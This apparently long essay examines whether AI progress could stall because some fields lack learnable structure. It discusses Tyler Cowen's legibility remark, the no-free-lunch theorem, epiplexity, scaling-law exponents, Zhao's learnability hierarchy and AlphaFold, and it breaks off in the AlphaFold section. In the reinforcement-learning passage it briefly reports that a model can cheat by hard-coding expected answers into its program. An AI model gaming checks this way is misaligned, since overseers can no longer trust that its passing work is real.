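# Could AI progress stall because some fields have too little learnable structure?

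## The claim that some fields may not yield to more intelligence

Most discussion of a slowdown in AI progress is about whether there will be enough chips, electricity and text to improve the systems. A less common concern is that some fields may have too little learnable structure, meaning regularities that a learner with limited data and computing power can find and use on new cases. In such a field, a stronger system would discover no more than a weaker one.

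The AI systems in question are models, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, often billions, that turn an input (such as a stretch of text) into an output (such as a guess at the next word). In training, a program runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the gap. The average gap across many examples is the prediction error. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run the model. For years developers have lowered prediction error by building larger models and using more compute, and the doubt is about when doing so will stop bringing worthwhile improvements.

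### Cowen's remark

On his podcast in January 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen what to expect from GPT-6 and GPT-7, future successors to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Cowen gives the exchange in *My new podcast with Dwarkesh Patel*, using a transcript he corrected himself. He was unsure what the higher version numbers would mean and said the real gains might come from fitting models into people's work. He doubted that, beyond a version he called GPT-5.5, anyone could just "turn up the dial on smarts" and have the system unite general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the smallest scales. Physicists have no accepted theory that joins the two.

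Patel asked why not. Cowen said that intelligence does not work that way and called this "a Hayekian point". He added that some of these problems may have no answer: "maybe the universe isn't that legible". He said that if it isn't, a GPT-11 hardly makes sense as a creature.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that no central planner can collect it. Cowen did not explain what this has to do with physics. The most likely link is a remark he made a few minutes earlier, which appears in the full transcript that Patel published. Cowen said that under any system no one mind understands the whole, and that a market finds "something that gets us into the next day" rather than computing an ideal equilibrium. If discovery resembles a market in this respect, it comes from making many partial attempts and discarding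 the ones that fail, and making one mind more intelligent is a poor way to speed it up.

Patel used Hayek's ideas to argue the opposite. He said there could be billions of copies of such a model, all talking to each other, and the decentralized order that emerged might be far more powerful than anyone expects. Cowen agreed that networks of AIs would be very productive. But he thought nobody yet understood what tacit knowledge (know-how that its owner cannot put into words) would mean for a machine, and he expected human behavior, law and regulation to create bottlenecks for the networks anyway.

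Patel's reply answers the Hayekian point well, but it doesn't address the remark about legibility, since a billion copies cannot find an answer that does not exist. Cowen had made two objections together, one about minds and one about the world, and different readers later took up different ones.

### What his readers took him to mean

In *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) interpreted Cowen as making a claim about minds, that nothing can be much more intelligent than a smart human, except perhaps by thinking faster. Mowshowitz called this view "superintelligence denialism" and connected it with Cowen's low opinion of what very high intelligence does for people. Cowen said in a later interview with Patel, at the Progress Conference 2024, that the labor market pays amazingly little for IQ.

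The label is a poor description of Cowen's current position, though. In a July 2026 talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) said he was completely willing to accept very powerful AI, and that current models are better than intellectuals like himself at knowing things. One of the models he named was "5.6", a version number already past his old threshold.

Another argument against the view Mowshowitz described does not depend on Cowen. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* argues that the human brain is far below the physical limit of efficient learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, brains have to satisfy biological constraints, and evolution searches blindly. It cites an estimate of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of remaining room for improvement. A range that wide supports little more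 than the claim that systems could learn more efficiently than humans do, and it doesn't show how much there is to learn.

Joy Buchanan, who writes for the blog Economist Writing Every Day, took Cowen more literally. She understood him to mean that the universe is not legible to our kind of intelligence, or at least to the kind that developers train on human writing. This claim is about the fit between a learner and the world, so another kind of mind might still succeed. It is also hard to test, because any failure by today's systems is consistent with it, and a success would show only that one more field is legible.

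Buchanan also quotes a YouTube commenter, trucid2, who agreed with Cowen about the difficulty but not about the reason for it. The commenter wrote that general relativity and quantum mechanics contradict each other on paper, yet the universe behaves consistently, so a consistent theory must be possible. There may be infinitely many ways to combine the two, the commenter argued, and only data can show which is right. The point about data is strong. The argument that a consistent theory must be possible is weaker, because a universe can behave consistently without having laws short enough for anyone to write down. The long success of physics does give a reason to expect short laws.

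Demis Hassabis took the opposing view in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024). He conjectured that a classical learning algorithm, one that runs on an ordinary rather than a quantum computer, can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

Buchanan returned to the question in July 2026 in Economist Writing Every Day's *Fable on Legibility*, where she put it to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. It answered that AI's recent successes had clustered in "maximally legible domains": mathematics with checkable proofs, protein structures with experimental ground truth, and contest problems with known answers. Buchanan asked whether this was the whole truth. The clustering fits at least one other explanation: developers looked for fields where they could measure success. In his lecture, Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: a huge space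 of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or an accurate simulator. The fields developers passed over may lack learnable structure, or only a clear way to measure success.

### Four different claims

"The universe isn't that legible" can mean at least four things, and they have little in common beyond the failure to get an answer.

Some fields may have no pattern to learn. Someone who has studied every past draw of a fair lottery will predict the next one no better than someone who has seen none, and no amount of compute changes that. Hassabis's conjecture is consistent with this because it covers only patterns that exist.

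A pattern or solution may exist but take too much computation to find. Suppose a couple must seat 60 wedding guests at three tables, and some pairs of guests refuse to share one. Checking a finished plan is easy because there are only 1,770 pairs to look at. If the guest list doubles, the number of pairs grows about fourfold. This growth is polynomial, meaning that it follows a fixed power of the problem's size. The number of possible plans grows exponentially, tripling with each added guest, and for 60 guests it is already about 4 × 10²⁸. A computer that tried a billion plans a second would need more than a trillion years to try them all. Patel's billions of copies would offer only limited help, because a billion such computers would still need about 1,300 years, and adding 19 guests would push the time back above a trillion years.

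Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, and NP for the class whose proposed solutions some method can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same. The seating problem is in NP, and no known method solves it in polynomial time for every possible guest list. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says he suspects that P and NP differ and that some problems are therefore out of practical reach for ordinary computers.

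A problem can have a huge number of possibilities and still yield to more intelligence. The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 because it had learned which moves were worth considering. According to Liron Shapira, who criticizes the argument, a speaker from the venture capital firm a16z argued that superintelligence is impossible because simulating pieces of our universe takes too much computation. If Shapira's paraphrase is fair, the argument needs the further assumption that a superintelligence would have to simulate those pieces in full and, unlike AlphaGo, could not find shortcuts.

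The laws governing a system may be known while their consequences remain unpredictable. School physics books explain how one billiard ball strikes another, but nobody can predict where all the balls will come to rest after a hard opening shot, because a tiny error in the angle of the cue grows with each collision. A more intelligent player with the same eyesight could predict the result only very slightly better. Finer measurement helps, but predicting each further collision requires another large improvement in precision.

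More intelligence may also fail to help when the available evidence fits several theories equally well. Suppose the last slice of cake is gone, two children were at home, and both have clean hands. There is a true answer and each theory is simple, but a brilliant detective working from the same kitchen does no better than a dull one. A single new piece of evidence, such as a crumb on a sleeve, could settle it. The YouTube commenter made this kind of complaint about quantum gravity. Cowen's 2026 talk is at least compatible with this idea. He expects gathering data for AIs to become perhaps the largest sector of the economy after healthcare, and running experiments to grow enormously too. However, he was forecasting jobs and did not connect this with legibility.

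### From a hard field to a stall

Suppose one of the four claims is true of some field, F. It is still a long way from there to the conclusion that AI progress stalls. Written out, the argument needs something like this:

1. Field F is intractable: no AI system can make the discoveries that people want from F at a feasible cost.
2. The obstacle lies in F itself, so better algorithms, more compute and new data will not remove it.
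3. Partial or approximate answers in F are not good enough.
4. Progress in other fields cannot make up for F, either because developers need results from F to build better AI systems, or because much of what people hope to get from AI lies in F and fields like it.
5. Therefore AI progress stalls.

Which premise is weakest depends on why F is hard. If evidence is missing, it is premise 2, since somebody may build an instrument that supplies the evidence. If the search takes too much computation, it is premise 3, because an imperfect solution can be good enough. For example, a seating plan that leaves one feuding pair together doesn't solve the formal problem, but it would work at most weddings. If F has no pattern at all, both premises hold, but the argument also requires F to be important, and it is hard to name an important field that is entirely random, like a lottery.

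The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which covers two kinds of stall. In the first, each new AI model can do nothing that the last one could not. In the second, models keep improving, but this does not lead to new discoveries, new medicines or higher incomes.

Cowen's own example gives little support to the idea that AI ability will stall, because an engineer can build a better language model without a theory of quantum gravity. A single hard field could halt the improvement of AI systems only if AI research drew on it, or if the field were AI research itself. Progress in AI research also may not bring progress in every other field. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the common expectation that superintelligence in every domain will arrive soon after AI systems take over AI research, and argues that automating that research is not sufficient. If he is right, models could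 rapidly get better at building their successors while some other field makes no progress.

A stall in achievement could happen more easily, because it doesn't require an illegible world, one with too little learnable structure. In the 2024 interview with Patel, Cowen argued that when one input becomes abundant, the others limit output more, and extra units of the abundant one are worth less. His example was clean water, which most of sub-Saharan Africa still cannot rely on, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. He guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which after 35 years would make the economy a little under a fifth larger than it would otherwise be. A drug that once took 20 years to develop might take 10, but it would still need clinical trials and regulatory approval. Patel objected that AI could give every barbershop,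 and not just Google, a thousand times as many workers, so the slow sectors need not stay slow. Whoever is right, disappointing growth would be poor evidence that the universe is illegible, because the need for pipes, permits and trials would also slow growth in a legible one.

By July 2026 Cowen was considering a milder possibility than either stall. He wondered whether the race between AI companies might at some point "end in asymptote", by which he meant that improvements would continue but stop accelerating. He said that economists are inclined to expect asymptotes, and asked his audience not to take his speculation as a technical judgment.

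## What learnable structure is and how it sets the returns to training

If progress in a field levels off, the cause may be the learner or the field itself. Starting with a world that has no learnable structure helps separate the two, because mathematicians have proved how badly every learner would do there.

### Learning without regularities

There are only four possible pictures made of two pixels that are each black or white. If each picture is labeled "cat" or "not cat", there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label all four. A learner sees three of the pictures with their labels and has to guess the label of the fourth. Two of the 16 labelings match the three labels it has seen, and they differ on the fourth picture. If all 16 labelings are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time, whatever method it uses.

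The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to problems of any size. Averaged over every possible labeling, any learning algorithm does exactly as well as a coin toss on cases it has not seen. The learner can only memorize the label of every picture, and *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) shows how quickly that becomes absurd. With n pixels there are 2ⁿ pictures and 2 to the power 2ⁿ labelings. Nine pixels allow about 10¹⁵⁴ labelings, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

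People can still learn to recognize cats because the theorem describes an average over all possible labelings, and the labeling they need to learn isn't drawn at random from these. Pictures that people call cats share whiskers and pointed ears, so the labels of old pictures carry information about new ones. A learner can use this information if its built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, suit the regularities in the pictures. Learning therefore needs both a world with regularities and a learner with a suitable bias. Buchanan's reading of Cowen, that some other kind of mind might succeed where ours fails, is a doubt about our bias, not about whether the world has regularities.

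Roberts points out that neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, can memorize random labels on pictures of pure noise, which no human could do. They are evidently not limited to patterns that people find meaningful, yet they generalize well on real pictures. He thought explaining this was the hard part of AI.

### How few numbers a law of physics needs

Roberts explains why physics is learnable by counting the parameters (numbers that someone has to measure) in a physical law. A system might have N variables with two possible values each, such as atoms that each act as a tiny magnet pointing up or down. In the most general case, any group of variables can have its own interaction, and the law has to give the strength of each one. There are about 2ᴺ groups, so the law needs about 2ᴺ parameters.

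For N = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ parameters, about as many as the system has possible states (2¹⁰⁰), so the "law" would be no shorter than a table with an entry for each state. A laboratory that measured a billion parameters a second would need 40 trillion years to measure them all, and, as in the no-free-lunch world, no measurement would help to predict the next one.

The laws that physicists have found obey three restrictions, and each one shrinks the count.

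| What the law allows | Parameters | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any group of variables can interact | about 2ᴺ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| At most k variables interact at once | about Nᵏ/k! | about 4 million, if k = 4 |
| Only neighbors on a d-dimensional grid interact | about Nd | about 200, if d = 2 |
| Neighbors interact with the same strength everywhere | does not grow with N | 1 |

The first restriction is that interactions involve few variables. When an electron meets its antiparticle and the pair turns into two particles of light, only four particles take part. The second is locality, which means that an experiment on the moon cannot affect one on Earth until a signal has had time to arrive. The third is that the laws are the same everywhere, so a physicist who measures the electron's charge on Earth doesn't need to measure it again on the moon. Roberts calls the general property sparsity,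 meaning that a theory describes far more experiments than it has parameters.

Roberts speculates that the world is sparse because observers are themselves small, local parts of it. If everything interacted with everything, any disturbance would affect the whole system at once, and a local observer would have nothing to track. This may explain why fundamental physics has regularities to find, but it is a much weaker reason for optimism about other fields. A law that is short in one set of variables can be impractically long in another, so a learner who records the wrong quantities may never see the short version. A short law can also have consequences that are very hard to work out. Roberts describes the path from microscopic physics through biology to psychology as "probably too daunting for any entity short of a superintelligence".

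### Entropy and epiplexity

Counting the parameters of a law does not show how much a learner can get out of the data the law produces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a way to measure this. The measure builds on entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and 1,000 flips have 1,000 bits. Entropy does not account for how much computation an observer would need to make the best possible predictions.

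Suppose you want to send some data to a friend in as few bits as possible. You first send a program that assigns a probability to every possible dataset. Then you send the actual data in a code that uses few bits for whatever the program considers likely. The total length is

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program P in bits, X is the data, P(X) is the probability that the program gives to X, and E[ ] means the average over the data that might occur. Finzi and colleagues allow only programs that run within a time limit T. Among those, they take the program P* that makes the total smallest, and they give its two parts names. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T(X). The remaining bits, which P* cannot predict, are the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

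For 1,000 coin flips, P* is a very short program that treats all outcomes as equally likely, and the time-bounded entropy is 1,000 bits. For the repeating string 010101..., P* is also very short, but the time-bounded entropy is close to zero. Both have little epiplexity, because the coin flips contain nothing to learn and the repeating string contains very little. English text has a lot, because a program that predicts it well must contain grammar, facts and habits of reasoning.

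Because of the time limit, a string with little entropy by Shannon's measure can still look random. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell apart from coin flips. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the string has only 256 bits of Shannon entropy. Someone with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds (about 10⁷⁷) until one matched the beginning of the string, then predict the rest. An observer with realistic computing time cannot do this, and knowing the generator's short program doesn't help without the seed. Finzi and colleagues proved that for any observer limited to polynomial time, the time-bounded entropy of such a string is almost its full length, and its epiplexity is hardly more than a constant. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, though modern encryption relies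 on the same assumption.

A field with no pattern and a field whose pattern takes too much computation to find can look identical to any learner that could be built, so a system's failure to learn does not alone show which kind of field it is in. *Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) applies this idea to markets, where the same prices may be noise to one investor and a usable pattern to another with better data or more computing power. The paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how much structure any real market has.

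### Measuring structure from training curves

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the loss, or prediction error, measured here in bits. They subtract the final loss from the loss at each training step and add up the differences, which gives the area between the training curve and its final level. If the loss starts 3 bits above its final value and falls in a straight line over a million predictions, the area is 1.5 million bits. The area is small for coin flips, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once.

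The authors acknowledge that estimating the length of a program from this area is a heuristic. They also use a stricter method, in which they train a "student" network on data generated by a "teacher" network and count the bits needed to specify what the student sees. This takes two to ten times as long as the simpler method, which usually gives a figure several times larger. The absolute numbers therefore deserve little trust, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. A later paper, *Compositional Objectives* (2026), points out that neither method gives developers a signal that takes little compute and that they could use to adjust a model on each batch of training data.

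The clearest experiment involves elementary cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its present color and those of its two neighbors. A table with eight entries is enough to specify the rule. The researchers took random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens (the small units into which a program cuts text or other data). They compared three rules:

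- Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The models soon predicted it perfectly, so both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produces apparent disorder. The models made no progress, and the researchers measured maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces small shapes that move and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as compute grew, and the epiplexity was high.

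All three rules are equally short, and each is as local and uniform as Roberts could require. Evidently, even when laws are sparse, a bounded learner may be unable to predict what follows from them.

Two further experiments show how more compute can help. In one, the researchers ran rule 30 for only four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the model. The loss eventually reached its theoretical minimum, but the compute needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if the model were trying every way to fill them in. In the other, they let some models work through the intermediate steps of rule 54. With little compute, these did worse than models that predicted the answer directly, which had to learn a growing list of shapes and collisions. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and their measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably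 because they had found the eight-entry rule. Extrapolating from the smooth curve at small budgets would have missed that jump. The researchers think such cases are uncommon in natural data, where the simple underlying program usually takes too much compute to run.

A model can learn more from its training data even when its loss is higher. The researchers trained models on records of chess games, with either the moves or the final board given first. The board-first format is harder to predict because the model must work out which moves led to the position, and it produced both more leftover randomness and more epiplexity. Models trained on it did as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side had the advantage.

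Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of data under a fixed budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, with models of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then a collection of small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact shade of individual pixels. They suggest that text's high epiplexity is one reason training on it helps with so many other tasks. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. A biology dataset could therefore have high epiplexity without being useful for finding a cure.

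Computation can also make structure learnable. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), which applies these ideas to fundamental physics, gives simulated particle collisions as an example. The equations behind a simulation already contain everything it produces, but a learner with limited computing power can extract much more from the simulated collisions than from the equations.

### What a scaling law predicts

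A training curve describes one model. A scaling law describes how the final loss changes across models of different sizes, and a common form is

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the model's loss on text it has not seen, usually averaged per token. N now stands for the number of the model's adjustable parameters, and D for the number of tokens in its training data. A/Nᵃ is the error from the model being too small, and B/Dᵇ is the error from too little data. A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however large N and D become. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

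If developers divide their compute well between model size and data, the reducible error, L − E, falls as a power of compute. With an illustrative exponent of −0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

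Whether diminishing returns to training amount to a stall depends heavily on the exponent that relates error to compute. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that reducible error falls as compute to the power −1/6, which they find consistent with data from two families of language models. If they are right, ten times the compute removes 32% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes only 64 times the compute.

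The estimate of E, the irreducible loss, also matters. Suppose the loss is 3, of which 1.8 is irreducible, and the reducible part scales as compute to the power −1/6. Ten times the compute brings the total down to about 2.62. An analyst who left E out of the formula would see the total fall by 13% and infer an exponent of about −0.06. The returns to training can look nearly exhausted or quite large from the same runs, depending on how much of the loss one believes can be removed.

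In theory, the irreducible loss E is the entropy of the text, because several words can follow "my favorite color is" and no model can be sure which comes next. In practice, researchers estimate E by extrapolating from models they have trained, so it doesn't directly measure the absence of pattern. If someone trained a series of models on pseudorandom binary strings, the loss would stay flat and the fitted E would be close to one bit per digit, although an observer who knew the seed could predict every digit. The fitted E is therefore the loss that learners of the kind tested can't remove, at budgets not too far beyond those tested.

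A slow fall in loss is also not evidence that a field has little structure. Finzi and colleagues combined the scaling law with their simpler estimate and found that a smaller data exponent, which means a slower fall in loss, goes with more epiplexity in a large dataset. The loss falls slowly because there is so much to learn. If a field had too little structure, the loss would soon level off.

### Where the exponent comes from

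If the exponent reflects the structure of a field, developers could use it to predict how well scaling will work there. Two well-known explanations link the exponent to this structure.

One explanation is geometric. A photograph may have a million pixels, but if it shows a fixed statue under a lamp that can move up, down, left and right, two numbers determine the picture. All such photographs lie on a two-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of possible pictures. A model fills in the gaps between its examples more accurately when the examples are close together. On a d-dimensional surface, halving the distance between neighboring examples takes 2ᵈ times as many examples. If the error is proportional to that distance, it falls as the number of examples to the power −1/d. With twenty dimensions, the exponent would be −0.05. On this account, scaling works best in fields where few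 things vary independently.

In the other explanation, a model learns many separate skills, such as adding small numbers or closing a quotation mark. Some come up constantly and others almost never, and the model learns the common ones first. Suppose the k-th most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/k². After the model has learned the first n skills, the combined frequency of the rest is proportional to about 1/n, so learning twice as many skills halves the error. But the skill at position 2n is a quarter as common as the one at position n, so learning it takes about four times the data. The error therefore falls in proportion to the data to the power −1/2. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the general result that power-law task frequencies lead to a power law in the loss, but questions how well the simplified models behind such results represent natural language.

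Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) tested a different link between data and exponent in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated. With little data, sampling noise hides these correlations, so a model can use only the last few words to predict the next one. More data lets it use words further back. How much this helps depends on how fast correlations fade with distance (β) and how fast uncertainty about the next word shrinks with more context (γ). The predicted data exponent is γ/(2β).

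They measured γ as about 0.33 in a collection of simple children's stories and 0.27 in Wikipedia articles, trained two types of language model from scratch on each, and found that the slopes of the loss curves matched the predictions well. This is the best evidence so far that a property of the data sets the exponent. However, counting word sequences directly is infeasible, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, which means the prediction is not fully independent of the loss curves it predicts. They also tested only two collections of text, with models much smaller than commercial ones, and they cite experiments in which power laws appeared even though the models were trained on random walks on networks that had no power laws built in.

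Liu and Gore take the opposite view, that the exponents come mostly from the design of the models. A language model's last step turns scores into probabilities. As the right word's probability approaches 1, the training signal fades, which makes the error fall as training time to the power −1/3. Two other errors fall in inverse proportion to the model's width and depth, respectively. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count grows as the cube of either, so these errors fall as model size to the power −1/3. Compute is proportional to model size times data, so when both grow in proportion, the error falls as compute to the power −1/6.

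In support, Liu and Gore cite Chinchilla, a family of models whose developers reported a data exponent of 0.28. A later replication got 0.37. Both are near 1/3, but the gap between two analyses of the same models also shows that such data give only a rough estimate of the exponent. Liu and Gore call their work a position paper and say the idea needs more verification.

If Liu and Gore are right, a field's structure affects the constants A, B and E but not the exponents. A field with twice another's reducible error at every compute budget would then need 64 times the compute to reach the same reducible error, but it could still reach it. If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the gap between an easy field and a hard one can keep growing with scale. Both results may also be right in different regimes, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied models short of data and Liu and Gore mainly considered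 models that see each piece of text once. Training one model design on several kinds of data with very different values of γ/(2β) would help settle the question.

### Zhao's hierarchy of learnability

All of this concerns prediction from a fixed set of examples. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) looks instead at the kind of feedback a learner gets and sorts tasks into five levels.

| Level | Feedback | What more scale achieves, according to Zhao | Example |
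|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: rival hypotheses produce identical observations | Nothing | A performance metric that people have learned to game completely |
| 1 | Adversarial: the target shifts in response to the learner | Unstable results | Ranking web pages whose owners want to be first |
| 2 | Noisy: each observation is unreliable, but the average is informative | Progress that depends on the amount of data | Recognizing images |
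| 3 | Indirect: evidence can refute a hypothesis but never confirm it | Progress with no confirmation of success | Learning a language from correct sentences only |
| 4 | Direct: a mechanical check gives an immediate verdict | Predictable progress | Checking a formal proof |

Zhao's central claim is that the limit on progress depends less on model size than on whether a task is learnable. He uses this to explain why AI has become good at programming, where a compiler rejects faulty code and points to the faulty line.

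The claim is true almost by definition at Level 0, where no possible evidence separates the rival hypotheses. Level 1 is also useful because it covers structure that disappears when someone uses it. Noguer i Alonso says trading profits, for example, shrink as more of the market learns the same pattern. A better model would earn more for a while, but then the market would change.

The top of the hierarchy is less convincing, because an answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find, as with the wedding seating plan. Zhao's own example of a function that is easy to compute and hard to learn is AES, a standard method of encryption. Anyone with a few messages and their encrypted versions can check a guessed key immediately, which is Level 4 feedback, but no known method can find the key in a feasible time. The hierarchy ranks the quality of feedback but not the difficulty of search, which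 is a separate obstacle.

The contrast between task and model size is also too sharp. In the rule 30 experiment with hidden cells, the task determined how much compute was needed, but a larger compute budget always let the model handle more hidden cells. With rule 54, the best solution to the same task changed once the budget passed a threshold. Zhao also concedes that a task that is unlearnable in the worst case may be learnable on the cases that occur in practice, and that people can redesign a task to give better feedback. He gives programming as an example, placing learning from existing programs at Level 3, with compilers and tests adding Level 4 feedback. A task's level can therefore change, which makes it a poor basis for predicting a permanent ceiling. Zhao's paper contains no experiments, and six entries in the reference list of its February 2026 version have "PLACEHOLDER" in place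 of the author's name.

### Why irreducible loss on human text does not cap ability

E measures how unpredictable people's writing is, and much of that unpredictability has nothing to do with ability, so E does not mark the point where language models stop getting smarter. For example, being unable to guess which sandwich a stranger had for lunch does not make a model worse at chemistry.

When text does test ability, predicting it perfectly can take more skill than writing it. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who gave the example of a murder mystery. To predict the killer's name when the book reveals it, a model has to solve the case from the clues, whereas the author may simply have chosen the killer first. Someone can also multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads from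 left to right has to factor the product to predict what comes next. A model that reached the true entropy of such text would be better than people at some things.

Systems can also learn without imitating anyone. If a model learns chess by predicting the moves of human players, its loss has a floor, because different players choose different moves in the same position. A model that reached that floor and played the way it predicts would blunder as often as they do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, was given the rules but no human games. It learned by playing against itself, using each game's result as feedback, and became stronger than any human. The irreducible loss on human moves did not limit how well it could play. Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero to show that computation can create information for a bounded learner. The rules and the learning method are short to describe, but the trained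 network holds megabytes of knowledge about chess.

The same method, called reinforcement learning, works in principle wherever a system can verify its attempts, for example by running a program's tests or checking a proof. Zhao is skeptical, arguing that a pass or fail is a single bit that doesn't show where the mistake was, and that a model can cheat by writing the expected answers into its program. He cites Cui and colleagues (2025), who found that language models trained this way settle on a narrower range of outputs and stop exploring. He also cites Chu and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning can generalize beyond training examples that imitation merely memorizes, but only after some initial training by imitation. These problems are real, but none of them limits models to the level of human text.

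A model can learn by trial and error only if some of its attempts succeed. If it solves a kind of problem once in a thousand attempts, it gets a success to learn from after about a thousand tries. If it succeeds once in a trillion, a billion tries will almost certainly produce no successes. Imitating people first helps because it raises the success rate enough for trial and error to begin. Checking attempts also has to be quick. A computer can play out a game of chess in moments, but confirming the structure of a protein takes a laboratory experiment, so the number of trials depends on the laboratory as well as on compute.

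## Proteins and quantum matter: whether nature can be learned from data

When only a laboratory can check an answer, an AI system cannot learn from billions of quick attempts. It has to predict the results of new experiments from those of old ones. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects this to work very widely. The conjecture on his Nobel slides is about "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature", without specifying the pattern's size or kind.

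### Why Hassabis expects nature to be learnable

Hassabis gave his main reason in a July 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He argued that the natural things around today are the ones that lasted, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution removed organisms that did not work, weathering shaped the mountains, and the remaining planets are in orbits that stayed stable. This filtering means natural systems are not a random sample of everything possible, so a neural network may be able to learn what they have in common.

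His other reason is that developers can do most of the computation in advance. Training a network takes an enormous amount of computation, but developers do it once, and the trained network then narrows down the options for every new case. In Hassabis and Manyika, he says that discussions of what computers can feasibly solve do not normally consider this training, and that the network's answers are approximate.

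The argument from survival has a gap, because natural selection sometimes favors being unpredictable. A moth that hears a bat swerves erratically and escapes because the bat cannot predict its path. Survival is a good reason to expect regularity only when something survives because it behaves regularly, like a protein that has to fold into the same shape every time.

Hassabis also argues that because proteins fold within milliseconds, there must be a quick route to the folded shape, and a computer that imitated the physics could follow it. That shows the physical process is quick, but an ordinary computer might still be very slow to imitate it, because physics is quantum mechanical and some quantum processes appear to take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. This difference in speed matters little for proteins but a great deal for some other kinds of matter.

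He names two possible exceptions to the conjecture. One is chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences lead to unrelated outcomes. The other is man-made or abstract problems, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. He says that if there are no patterns in the numbers, a model has nothing to learn, and a quantum computer may be needed.

Factoring does contain a pattern, though, and quantum computers are useful because they can find it. For example, 15 can be factored using the powers of 7. Dividing these powers by 15 leaves the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat in a cycle of length 4. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

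For a number with hundreds of digits, the cycle is usually far too long to find by listing remainders, and no published method lets an ordinary computer find it in a feasible time. Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm finds it quickly. A problem can therefore have plenty of structure that no known classical learner can use. This is a more serious problem for Hassabis's conjecture than an absence of patterns, which the conjecture does not cover.

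### What AlphaFold learned

Hassabis's best example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. A typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, the same number as a chain of 300 links with ten possible positions for each link. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe.

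Real proteins avoid this because the forces between the links pull the chain toward its final shape in stages. If the links settled one at a time, with ten tries each, the chain would need 3,000 tries instead of 10³⁰⁰. Real folding is messier because the links affect each other, but this simplified case shows how a short search can find the right shape among a vast number of possibilities.

Protein folding met all three of Hassabis's conditions for a suitable problem. A protein has a huge number of possible shapes. Biologists had already worked out 150,000 to 170,000 structures (he has given both figures), sometimes spending years on a single one. Success is also easy to measure, by comparing the positions of the atoms in the predicted and measured structures. A contest called CASP has tested prediction programs this way every two years since 1994. The programs had improved little in the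 decade before the first AlphaFold entered in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy, which Hassabis defines as an average error of less than the width of an atom.

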